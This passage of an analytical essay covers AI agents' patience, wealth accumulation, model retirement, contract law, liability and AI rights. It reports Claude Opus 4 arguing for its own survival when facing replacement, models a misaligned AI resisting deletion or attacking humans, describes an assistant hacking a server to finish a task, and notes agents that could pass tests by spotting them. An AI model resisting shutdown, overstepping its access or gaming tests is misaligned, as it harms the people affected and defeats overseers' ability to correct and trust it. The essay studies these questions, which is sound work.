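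In experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most people cheat in a round they know is the last. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that human cooperation in the last round is typically 10 to 20 per cent. The economist Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of a known length with games that could end at random after any round. Players cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last, even though both kinds had the same expected length.

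Working life provides some evidence too. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991) found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years in office, when a successor would get the benefit. Executives who owned more of the company's shares cut it less, presumably because they would still own the shares after they left.

A business name can have the same effect on honesty, as the economist David Kreps showed in 1990. A baker about to retire has no future sales to lose, but he can sell the bakery, and a buyer will pay more for one that people trust. So people already get some of the benefits of a longer life by trading through firms that can outlive them.

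An agent that expects no last round wouldn't face the retiring baker's temptation. Affonso's experiments suggest how today's language models behave when they know which round is the last. He told 25 models that they would play ten rounds, with the same payoffs as above. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated at first, but did so 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Affonso thinks the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end.

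In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models that each round of a game had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of being the last. The models often mentioned how long the game might go on when they explained their moves. Google's Gemini adapted its play to the conditions, while OpenAI's models mostly kept cooperating, even in tournaments where others exploited them. Newer models have since surpassed these small ones, but the results suggest that how an agent plays a round that could be its last depends at least as much on its training as on the incentives that game theory describes.

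### The most patient owner

Suppose an agent and a family start with the same capital and both earn 5 per cent a year. The agent reinvests all of its return, but the family spends some, so the family's capital grows by only 2 per cent a year. After 100 years the agent's capital has multiplied about 131 times and the family's about 7 times. If the founder and each descendant have two children, and they all marry people without money, eight great-grandchildren share the family's capital, and each has slightly less than the founder started with.

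Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, speculated in 1928 that such differences would divide society into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none (Mitra and Sorger, *On Ramsey's conjecture*). Becker showed in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) that an economy can settle into this state.

A dollar saved at a return r becomes 1 + r dollars next year, which a household with discount factor δ values today at δ(1 + r). The household saves while this value is above 1 and spends its capital when it is below 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 therefore saves as long as the return is above about 2 per cent, while a family with a discount factor of 0.95 needs about 5.3 per cent. At first both save. As capital becomes plentiful, its return falls to, say, 4 per cent, and the family spends while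 the agent continues to save. The return stops falling at about 2 per cent, and by then the family has only its wages. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that each household's patience never changes, everybody earns the same return, nobody can borrow against future wages, and there are no taxes or bad luck. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a steady inflow of people who start with nothing, and find that less patient people may then keep some of the capital.

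The households in Becker's model do not die either. They are in effect families that care about their descendants as much as about themselves, so an AI agent competing with such a family gains nothing from immortality. It does gain if people care less about what happens after their death. If an agent and a person both have a yearly discount factor of 0.98, but the person also has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year and no interest in heirs, the person's effective discount factor is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. By Becker's logic, even this small difference eventually leaves the agent owning the capital.

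#### Would automation make it come true?

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that saving by the rich has so far tended to correct itself, because extra capital earns less and makes workers more valuable. A third hammer, for example, is little use to someone with two hands. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and nearly all income goes to its owners. Becker's impatient households could still live on their wages, but in this economy wages would be a tiny share of income.

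Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient of income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person gets everything, might then reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63. Because some people save more than others, Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with those who start richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk and can best commit to continuing.

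Heirs who squander money have long helped to break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect families to guard against this with trusts that support descendants but don't let them spend the capital quickly. They also say it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a policy than a person. A man who resolves at 30 to save almost everything may change his mind at 60, and his children never made the resolution. An agent could in principle follow the same instruction for 300 years.

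The essay drew quick replies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examined its claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. He found that the argument mixed together many separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complained that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

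A reader's comment under the essay disputes the most important assumption here, that people will go on owning the capital. The commenter expects AI systems to be better than people at identifying valuable new kinds of capital, so that the human share falls to roughly zero. This may be right in the long run, but the law doesn't currently let an agent own anything. Whatever it earns belongs to a person or company that can spend it. For now, then, how long the money stays invested depends on the owner's patience, unless the owner has given up the right to take it out.

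### Owners that outlived their founders

People have long dealt with owners that need not die. A monastery, a town or a company can hold property for as long as somebody runs it, and medieval rulers considered this a problem.

In thirteenth-century England, a lord made much of his money from the deaths of his tenants. An heir paid to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the income from the land until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he got the land back. A monastery never died or left a child as heir, so whoever gave it land deprived the lord of these gains for good. Lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I banned such gifts and allowed lords to seize land given in spite of the ban. He mostly wanted to protect lords' income, including his own, and the ban had little to do with equality.

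Kings soon began selling licences to ignore the ban. Donors also got around it by giving land to friends, who held it for a monastery's benefit. Parliament stopped this in 1391 and extended the ban to towns and guilds, since they didn't die either. The laws made it more expensive for the Church to acquire land, but it remained one of the largest landowners in England until Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s and took their property.

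Modern inheritance taxes have the same weakness, because they apply only when somebody dies. Britain deals with this by charging many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. Capital growing at 5 per cent a year would still multiply about 71 times in a century under the full charge, compared with 131 times without it.

Families also tried to keep land forever, by leaving it so that it passed from heir to heir and none of them could sell it. From 1682 English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future an owner can control property. Roughly, a gift is valid only if it is certain to either have a definite owner or fail within 21 years of the death of someone already alive. A man could leave a farm to his first grandchild to reach 21, but not to his first descendant to become a bishop, because that might not happen for centuries.

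The rule still allowed fortunes to accumulate for decades. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune, about £600,000, to grow until all the sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death had died. At 5 per cent a year, it would have reached nearly £11 million by 1856, when the last of them died. The courts upheld the will, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such schemes for the future. But decades of lawsuits and poor management consumed so much of the growth that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

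More recently, many American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities or extended its period to centuries, partly to attract trust business. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach (2005) estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. This supports Trammell and Patel's concern that countries would struggle to tax capital that can easily move. They expect automation to make this harder. If capital earned 100 per cent a year, an investor could have twice as much in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year, just by putting all new investment there.

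Most companies don't last long, so they are weaker evidence for the danger of undying owners than one might expect. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) found that about half of publicly traded American companies disappear within roughly ten years, mostly through mergers, and that old firms are as likely to disappear as young ones. Companies that survive usually pay part of their profits to shareholders, who can spend the money.

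Laws against undying owners are only part of the reason they have not ended up with everything. The people who ran these institutions also spent money and made mistakes, and rulers sometimes confiscated what was left. An AI agent managing a fortune might spend less and make fewer mistakes. The state could still confiscate the fortune if it remained stronger than the owner.

### How long do AI agents last?

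So far, AI models have had much shorter lives than merchants. Developers withdraw old models to free computers for new models. The table gives approximate lifetimes, counted from the date in each model's full name, using Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's published retirement schedule.

| Model | Date in its name | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
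| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-4o, August version | August 2024 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, but may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. If a customer has trained its own version of an OpenAI model, that version is retired along with the original.

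Customers can sometimes delay a model's retirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The model was known for flattering users, which may be one reason they protested.

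Notice of a model's retirement helps customers, but it also gives an agent a known last round. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took actions that Anthropic calls concerning when it had no other option.

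Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first retirement to follow the full process. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a blog. OpenAI's published retirement schedule doesn't mention preserving weights.

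These measures might reduce an agent's reasons to resist, but the evidence is thin. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for a group that opposes how laboratories retire models, reports that newer Claude models are much less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Or Anthropic may simply have trained them to talk about retirement more calmly, as it has said it wants to do.

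### What has to survive?

Whether an agent has a long future depends on what we count as the agent. A running instance may end when its task does, after a few minutes. The model behind it lasts a year or two. Stored weights can last for decades, but they don't trade, so they give an agent a future only if someone might run them again. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, calls preserving weights a good precedent but expresses doubt that it directly helps the models.

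An agent's goal can outlast the instances and models that pursue it. A shipping company could tell its agent to maximise profit over the next 50 years and replace the model every spring. An instance that really pursued this goal would have reason to deal honestly even in its last minute, because a scandal would hurt the company later. A chief executive who leaves with a large block of shares has a similar incentive. Claude Opus 4 objected more strongly to a successor with different values, which also fits the idea that a goal can matter more to an agent than its own survival, although behaviour in fictional scenarios is weak evidence.

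An instance that cares only about its score on today's task has no such reason to be honest, because it has nothing to lose tomorrow. Yet the company that owns it keeps whatever the instance gains by cheating and can reinvest the money for a century. Short-lived agents could therefore lead to the accumulation of wealth that people fear from immortal owners, without the honesty that a long future encourages. To prevent this, owners would have to reward agents for results that take months or years to appear, or bear the consequences when their agents cheat.

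An agent's trading partners have a different problem, because its behaviour can change while its name stays the same. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google redirects requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December 2026, so a customer's software keeps working with a different model behind it. The change in behaviour can be large. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent over several generations.

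An agent's good record may be a poor guide to how it will behave after its next upgrade. A supplier who agrees to wait three years for payment will probably outlast the model that placed the order, and will need to collect from the person or company behind it.

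## Can an AI agent be held to a contract?

The supplier can collect from the person or company that owns the agent, because the owner made the promise to pay and the agent only passed it on. Most of today's law takes this approach, which works well if the owner can pay. But owners can go bankrupt, hide, or lose track of what their agents are doing. Sutton has also suggested that some advanced agents might be better thought of as citizens, who have to keep their own promises.

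### What makes a promise binding?

Suppose a café owner orders a $3,000 oven and agrees to pay in a month. The seller knows who she is, and she has savings and a business to lose. Both of them can tell whether she has paid. If she hasn't, a court will hear his complaint and can order her to compensate him. If any one of these conditions is missing, he has to rely on her conscience and her hope of buying from him again.

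| What a contract needs | A human buyer | An AI agent today |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to hold responsible | A name and an address | A name that the owner can change, and perhaps thousands of copies |
| Something to lose | Savings, wages, a business | Nothing of its own |
| A breach that others can observe | Often clear, sometimes disputed | Detailed logs, which the owner usually keeps |
| A court | Can summon the buyer | Can summon only the owner |
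| A remedy | Damages, or prison for fraud | Damages from the owner, or an order to shut the agent down |

Even finding out whose agent did something can be hard. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to pause signups. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review of such incidents by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating.

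A breach by an AI agent is easier to observe than one by a person, because the agent can record every message it sends and every step it takes. But logs don't reliably show why it acted, which often matters in law. For example, a seller who fails to deliver has broken a contract, and has also committed fraud if they never meant to deliver.

### Who answers for an agent's deals?

American law has long allowed software to form contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the versions in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions* and West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. The parties are the people or firms that use the software, so if a hotel's agent sells a room to a traveller's agent without anyone reviewing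 the sale, the hotel owes the traveller a room.

In the best-known case about a chatbot's promises, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the refund and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), the Canadian tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada had to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

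Lawyers sometimes cite the case for more than it decided. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't rule that a chatbot's promise is a contract. It was also a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings bind only the parties, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*.

The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose you tell your agent to buy a chair for up to $500, and it orders $5,000 worth of chairs. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* says American courts will probably apply the rules they use for human representatives. You didn't authorise the order, but you may still have to pay if you gave the seller good reason to think you had, or if you knowingly keep the chairs. According to Mondaq, the wider question of who is responsible for an AI agent is unsettled. The supplier of the software may also be liable.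 In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a company that supplied AI screening tools to employers.

An agent may also need more than its owner's permission to trade. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* explains that the court gave a merchant's express ban priority over a user's permission, so the agent may have broken federal hacking law. If other courts agree, agents will be able to trade only with sellers that allow them.

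If an agent does serious damage, its builder and its user will each want the other to pay. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make both liable, even criminally, when agents hack something. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

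There may be many more possible defendants than these two. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* lists the companies that supplied the model, the tools, the platform and the cloud, as well as the business that deployed the agent and the person who used it. In its example, an assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down, so the assistant hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Nobody told it to do that, and each company controlled only part of what happened.

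#### Bans on AI personhood

Legal personhood is the legal standing to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Several US states have decided in advance that AI can't have it, starting with Idaho in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*.

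In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) listed bills in five more states as pending that June. One was Tennessee's, although *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it as already law. The Regulatory Review article objects that such laws close the question permanently, which seems too strong because a later legislature can repeal them.

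The bans may also be easier to get around than they look. Idaho's statute *Personhood Status* expressly leaves corporations and other business entities as legal persons. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued years ago that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that software makes all the decisions, and then leave the company. Other lawyers doubt that a court would allow a company with no human members. If one did, an agent could have most of the benefits of legal personhood without legally being a person.

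### When nobody can pay

Suing an agent's owner is pointless if the owner has no money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it has too little to lose for a court's penalty to deter it.

Suppose a company's agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. By spending $30,000 on tests, the company could reduce the chance to 2 per cent, which would prevent $80,000 of damage on average. A rich company will run the tests because it would otherwise expect to pay $80,000 more in damages. A company with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the tests would save it only $8,000 on average and it will skip them. It would need at least $375,000 at stake for the tests to be worth their cost.

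A court could instead make companies pay for damage only if they were careless. A company that tested would then owe nothing even if its agent caused damage, so testing would be worth the cost for any company with at least $300,000. Shavell found that this rule generally gives people with limited assets more reason to be careful, though it doesn't solve the problem of the company with $100,000.

Most employees are judgment-proof as well. A shop assistant who burns down the shop can't pay for the damage, but the employer usually can, and the assistant also fears prison and being fired. An agent's owner, however, could be a company with $5,000 in the bank, and someone who runs 200 agents could set up a separate company for each. Courts can sometimes make the people behind a shell company pay, but they are reluctant to do so.

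In the worst case, there is no owner to find. An agent might run on rented servers that it pays for in cryptocurrency after its owner has died or abandoned it. A court could order the server company to switch it off, which would prevent further damage but compensate nobody. The order would also do little if the agent had copies elsewhere.

### What fills the gaps in a contract?

Even two rich and honest owners can run into trouble, because no contract covers everything. Suppose a café's agent and a coffee roaster's agent agree on 20 kilos of beans every Monday for a year at $15 a kilo. Then a frost doubles the price of beans, or one delivery smells of diesel. If the contract covers neither, human traders will usually call each other and agree on something, because they want to stay in business together and have similar ideas about what is fair. If they can't agree, a court can fill the gap.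 American sales law, for example, normally requires a dealer's goods to be fit for ordinary use even if nobody wrote that down.

Economists call such contracts incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that an AI system's reward is incomplete too, because the designer wants the system to behave well in every situation but can specify only some of them. The main reason, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), is that real applications involve too many possible situations and actions for anyone to list. Human contracts work anyway because laws and customs help fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to work out how a machine could use the same support.

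An agent that trades therefore has to deal with gaps in both its instructions and the contract, and each can make the other worse. If the café told its agent only to keep costs down, the agent may read every gap in the contract in the café's favour. It might refuse to pay for beans that arrived at 9:02 because the contract said nine o'clock, although a human buyer who did that would soon lose their suppliers.

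AI agents could write much longer contracts than people do. Two of them could negotiate 5,000 clauses in a second, covering problems such as frost, floods and smells. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which AI systems cooperated better when they could write formal contracts. But even a contract that long would leave some problems uncovered, and each new clause gives a clever agent something else to exploit.

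Courts could settle expensive disputes, but nobody will sue over a ten-cent deal. An AI arbitrator could handle millions of small disputes like that. It would need to be independent of both sides, so it shouldn't be a copy of either party's model.

The hope of future business also fills many gaps in contracts. A roaster who delivers bad beans in March may offer a discount in April, though no court would have ordered it. Hadfield and Koh point out that such informal arrangements depend on both sides being able to compensate each other, usually with money. Developers typically train today's agents for narrow goals, such as maximising the number of customers served. Such an agent has no use for a discount in April, so Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need some form of money or a record of favours to be repaid later.

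That leaves norms to hold an agent to its contracts. A language model is trained on so much human writing that it can probably describe what a decent trader would do about beans that smell of diesel, but it may not act that way itself. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. After that training, the model suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which it had not done before. So training an agent hard for one commercial purpose could damage the general decency that its contracts depend on.

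### Should agents have rights of their own?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, would go much further than making owners pay. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose this because they think these rights would make people safer, not because AI might have feelings.

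Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals differ from its owner's and which might escape control but can't be sure of defeating humanity. Its owner wants to delete or retrain it because a replacement with better goals would be worth more. The AI wants to prevent that, and it expects police and governments to help the owner. Threatening it with penalties achieves nothing, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs.

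| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between two traders, so both sides attack and get 1,000. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

Giving the AI only a right not to be deleted would not help much either. With these numbers, humans who exploit the AI could leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The AI would accept this rather than fight for 1,000, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans who gave the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would keep less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be the ones granting this right, and they could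 revoke it when it became burdensome.

Trade benefits both sides. For example, people could give an AI computing time for its own purposes in exchange for designing a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that every deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take what it earns. It needs a right to sue as well, or people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

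#### How strong is the model?

The figure of 1,667 leaves out the discount factor, δ. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting would in general just require more deals. However, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each deal that trade will end for good, for instance because the owner finds a way to delete the AI, all future trade is worth 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. The argument therefore depends on both sides being very confident that trade will continue, or on much larger gains from each deal, although the exact threshold isn't a prediction because the payoffs are invented.

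Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. By their own numbers it isn't, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. If p is the chance that the other side will trade peacefully, and V is what peaceful trade is worth, trading is better if

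p × V ≥ 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

If V is 6,000, each side must think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be peaceful. If V is 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. This is still an improvement on the original dilemma, where no amount of trust made peace the better choice.

As evidence that trade encourages peace, Salib and Goldstein cite research on India, where cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims tend to have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging about people, but they may not apply to AI agents, which can copy themselves.

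The proposal also requires humans to have something to sell. An AI could buy people's land and computers, but only until it owned them all, so Salib and Goldstein accept that human labour has to stay valuable. They rely on comparative advantage to keep it valuable, but people might then be able to trade without earning enough to live on. A promise of rights could also fail because power is shifting between humans and AIs.

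A common objection is that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that legal systems have ways to resolve these conflicts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm. A court could therefore allow an immediate pause and hold a hearing before anyone deleted the AI. This seems sensible for an AI that trusts the court, but one that expects to lose the hearing has a reason to resist the pause.

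Rights also don't immediately solve the judgment-proof problem. A newly independent agent would own nothing, so nobody could collect damages from it. If it later earned money, it could give that money to a copy of itself just before defaulting, as dishonest debtors do with their relatives. A court could deter the agent only once the agent had built up wealth it couldn't hide, and people have reason to worry about very patient agents building up wealth.

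### Duties, registers and insurance

Other proposals try to make agents reliable without first making them independent. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even if their owners would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this proposal builds on the law for human representatives, which has always assumed that a representative must obey the law whatever the employer wants.

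This would help if a company's owner told an agent to forge invoices. It would do less for ordinary contracts, since breaking one isn't usually a crime, and a trader who does so and pays damages has generally done all the law requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote today's laws for people, and that something harmless when a person does it may be harmful when billions of agents do it. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. And an owner who wants to cheat will look for an agent that doesn't obey the law.

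Hadfield and Koh start with identity, noting that people needed legal names before strangers could tax them or take them to court, and that American firms must register with a state before they can sue there. Agents have no comparable system, though some people have proposed identifiers for them. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or prevent. If an owner's only instruction is "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which of the agent's actions the owner authorised.

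Their other option is to give agents legal standing, as the law did for corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, provided it held assets a court could seize. Requiring a minimum amount of capital would address the judgment-proof problem, where a defendant has too little money to pay damages, but the minimum would have to cover the damage the agent could do.

A register would also need rules for handling past records. A permanent record of one accidental breach could ruin a good agent, but an agent that can erase its record has little reason to fear it. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical study by Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In his model, cooperation always breaks down if traders live very long, but it can sometimes last if they live for a medium length of time. So the prospect of a long future may do less to keep an agent honest if it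 can tamper with its record.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending existing digital identity laws to cover AI agents, and opposes letting AI companies own the register because of their conflict of interest. A company that ran it could, for example, obstruct the registration of a rival's agent. Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of oversight that work at machine speed, which they say would make the question of liability manageable but would not answer it.

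Joel Leibo and colleagues suggest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that society can put together as it finds useful, so the law needn't choose between full personhood and none. Their example is a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", which could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it would have to stick to its stated purpose, be transparent, avoid harming the wider system and maintain itself. Other agents might get a temporary version.

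A flexible bundle of rights and duties fits the variety of agents better than a single status would. But somebody has to enforce the duties, and an agent that can own property forever could eventually become too rich to discipline. A temporary bundle seems safer for that reason, although an agent near the end of its term would have less to lose. In Idaho, even a small bundle might be illegal if lawmakers called it personhood.

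#### Money set aside in advance

Traders have long had ways to do business with people they can't sue, and these would work for agents under existing law. One is a bond, which is money the agent's owner deposits and loses if the agent misbehaves. In the testing example, a bond of $375,000 would be enough to make testing worthwhile, but most small businesses couldn't spare that much.

In escrow, a neutral party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This ties up much less money and protects both buyer and seller. It doesn't protect outsiders whom the agent harms, and the neutral party still has to decide whether contaminated goods count as delivered.

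Insurance spreads the cost over many owners. In the same example, an insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover an untested agent, but about $20,000 for a tested one. An insured company would therefore spend $30,000 on tests to save $80,000 in premiums. But a company with only $100,000 won't buy insurance voluntarily, because without it the company expects to lose at most $10,000 a year, so the law would have to require insurance, as it does for cars.

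Such insurance already exists. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a startup called Armilla, to businesses that face lawsuits over underperforming AI products. Insurers normally rely on their customers not all making claims at once. If 10,000 businesses use copies of one model, a single flaw could lead them all to claim together and bankrupt the insurer, so an insurer would have to limit how many copies of a model it covers.

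### Agents that can read each other

In one respect, software might keep promises better than people do, because programs could read each other's code before they deal. Hobbes's trader couldn't go first because he couldn't see into the other trader's mind.

Moshe Tennenholtz's program for cooperating with copies needs only one rule:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, be honest. Otherwise, cheat.*

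If two owners both submit this program to play the trading game once, each gets 3. An owner who secretly switches gets 1 with a program that always cheats and 0 with one that is always honest. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, because neither owner can do better by replacing their own program. This works without a court, and even if the two never meet again. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard had found the same trick in the 1980s.

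Letting agents read each other's code makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, since neither owner gains by changing only their own program.

The program is also too strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it cheats if the other program differs by even a single comment, which has no effect on what a program does. So two honest owners who hired different programmers would never cooperate.

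Researchers have found two ways around this. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will be honest, and is honest if it finds one. When two such programs meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem lets both complete the proof, even though each one's honesty depends on the other's. This works even if their code differs. Such a program is never honest with one that cheats it.

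A program can also simulate its partner. If each program only simulated the other, every simulation would start another and they would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by acting honestly without running a simulation in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. In the rest, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two of these programs always end up honest, usually after a few dozen simulations at most. An owner who submits a program that always cheats against this one gets 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for honesty.

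These programs are short enough to read, but a large language model consists mostly of hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can yet tell from them how it will behave. Hadfield and Koh describe the workings of such networks as still largely mysterious. A trading partner therefore can't verify that a model is honest by inspecting it.

Comparing texts is easier in principle, because two agents could compare short digital fingerprints of their weights. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the owner has the right file, and the owner might be running a different one. Even if their weights are identical, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions, and sharing those would reveal the highest price the buyer will pay. If the agents kept their instructions private, one of them could have an order to cheat on the last delivery.

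An agent needs a partner's weights to simulate it, and AI companies guard these because anyone who had them could run the product without paying. Testing can also miss rare behaviour. An agent that cheats at random in one deal out of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 test runs, and one that can tell a test from a real deal might pass them all.

For now, agents could use escrow without reading the weights, with a short program holding the money instead of a neutral person. Both sides would pay into an account that the program controls, and the program would release the payment once it had checked the delivery. This suits goods that a program can check, such as a file or an hour of computing time, but the program couldn't check whether coffee smelled of diesel. It would also have to be free of flaws like the one that let a thief empty Beanstalk.

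## Why would a stronger agent trade when it could take?

Courts, bonds and insurance work only if somebody is strong enough to make a defaulter pay. An agent that nobody can overpower needs another reason to keep its bargains. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their anger. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they would have no real property, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

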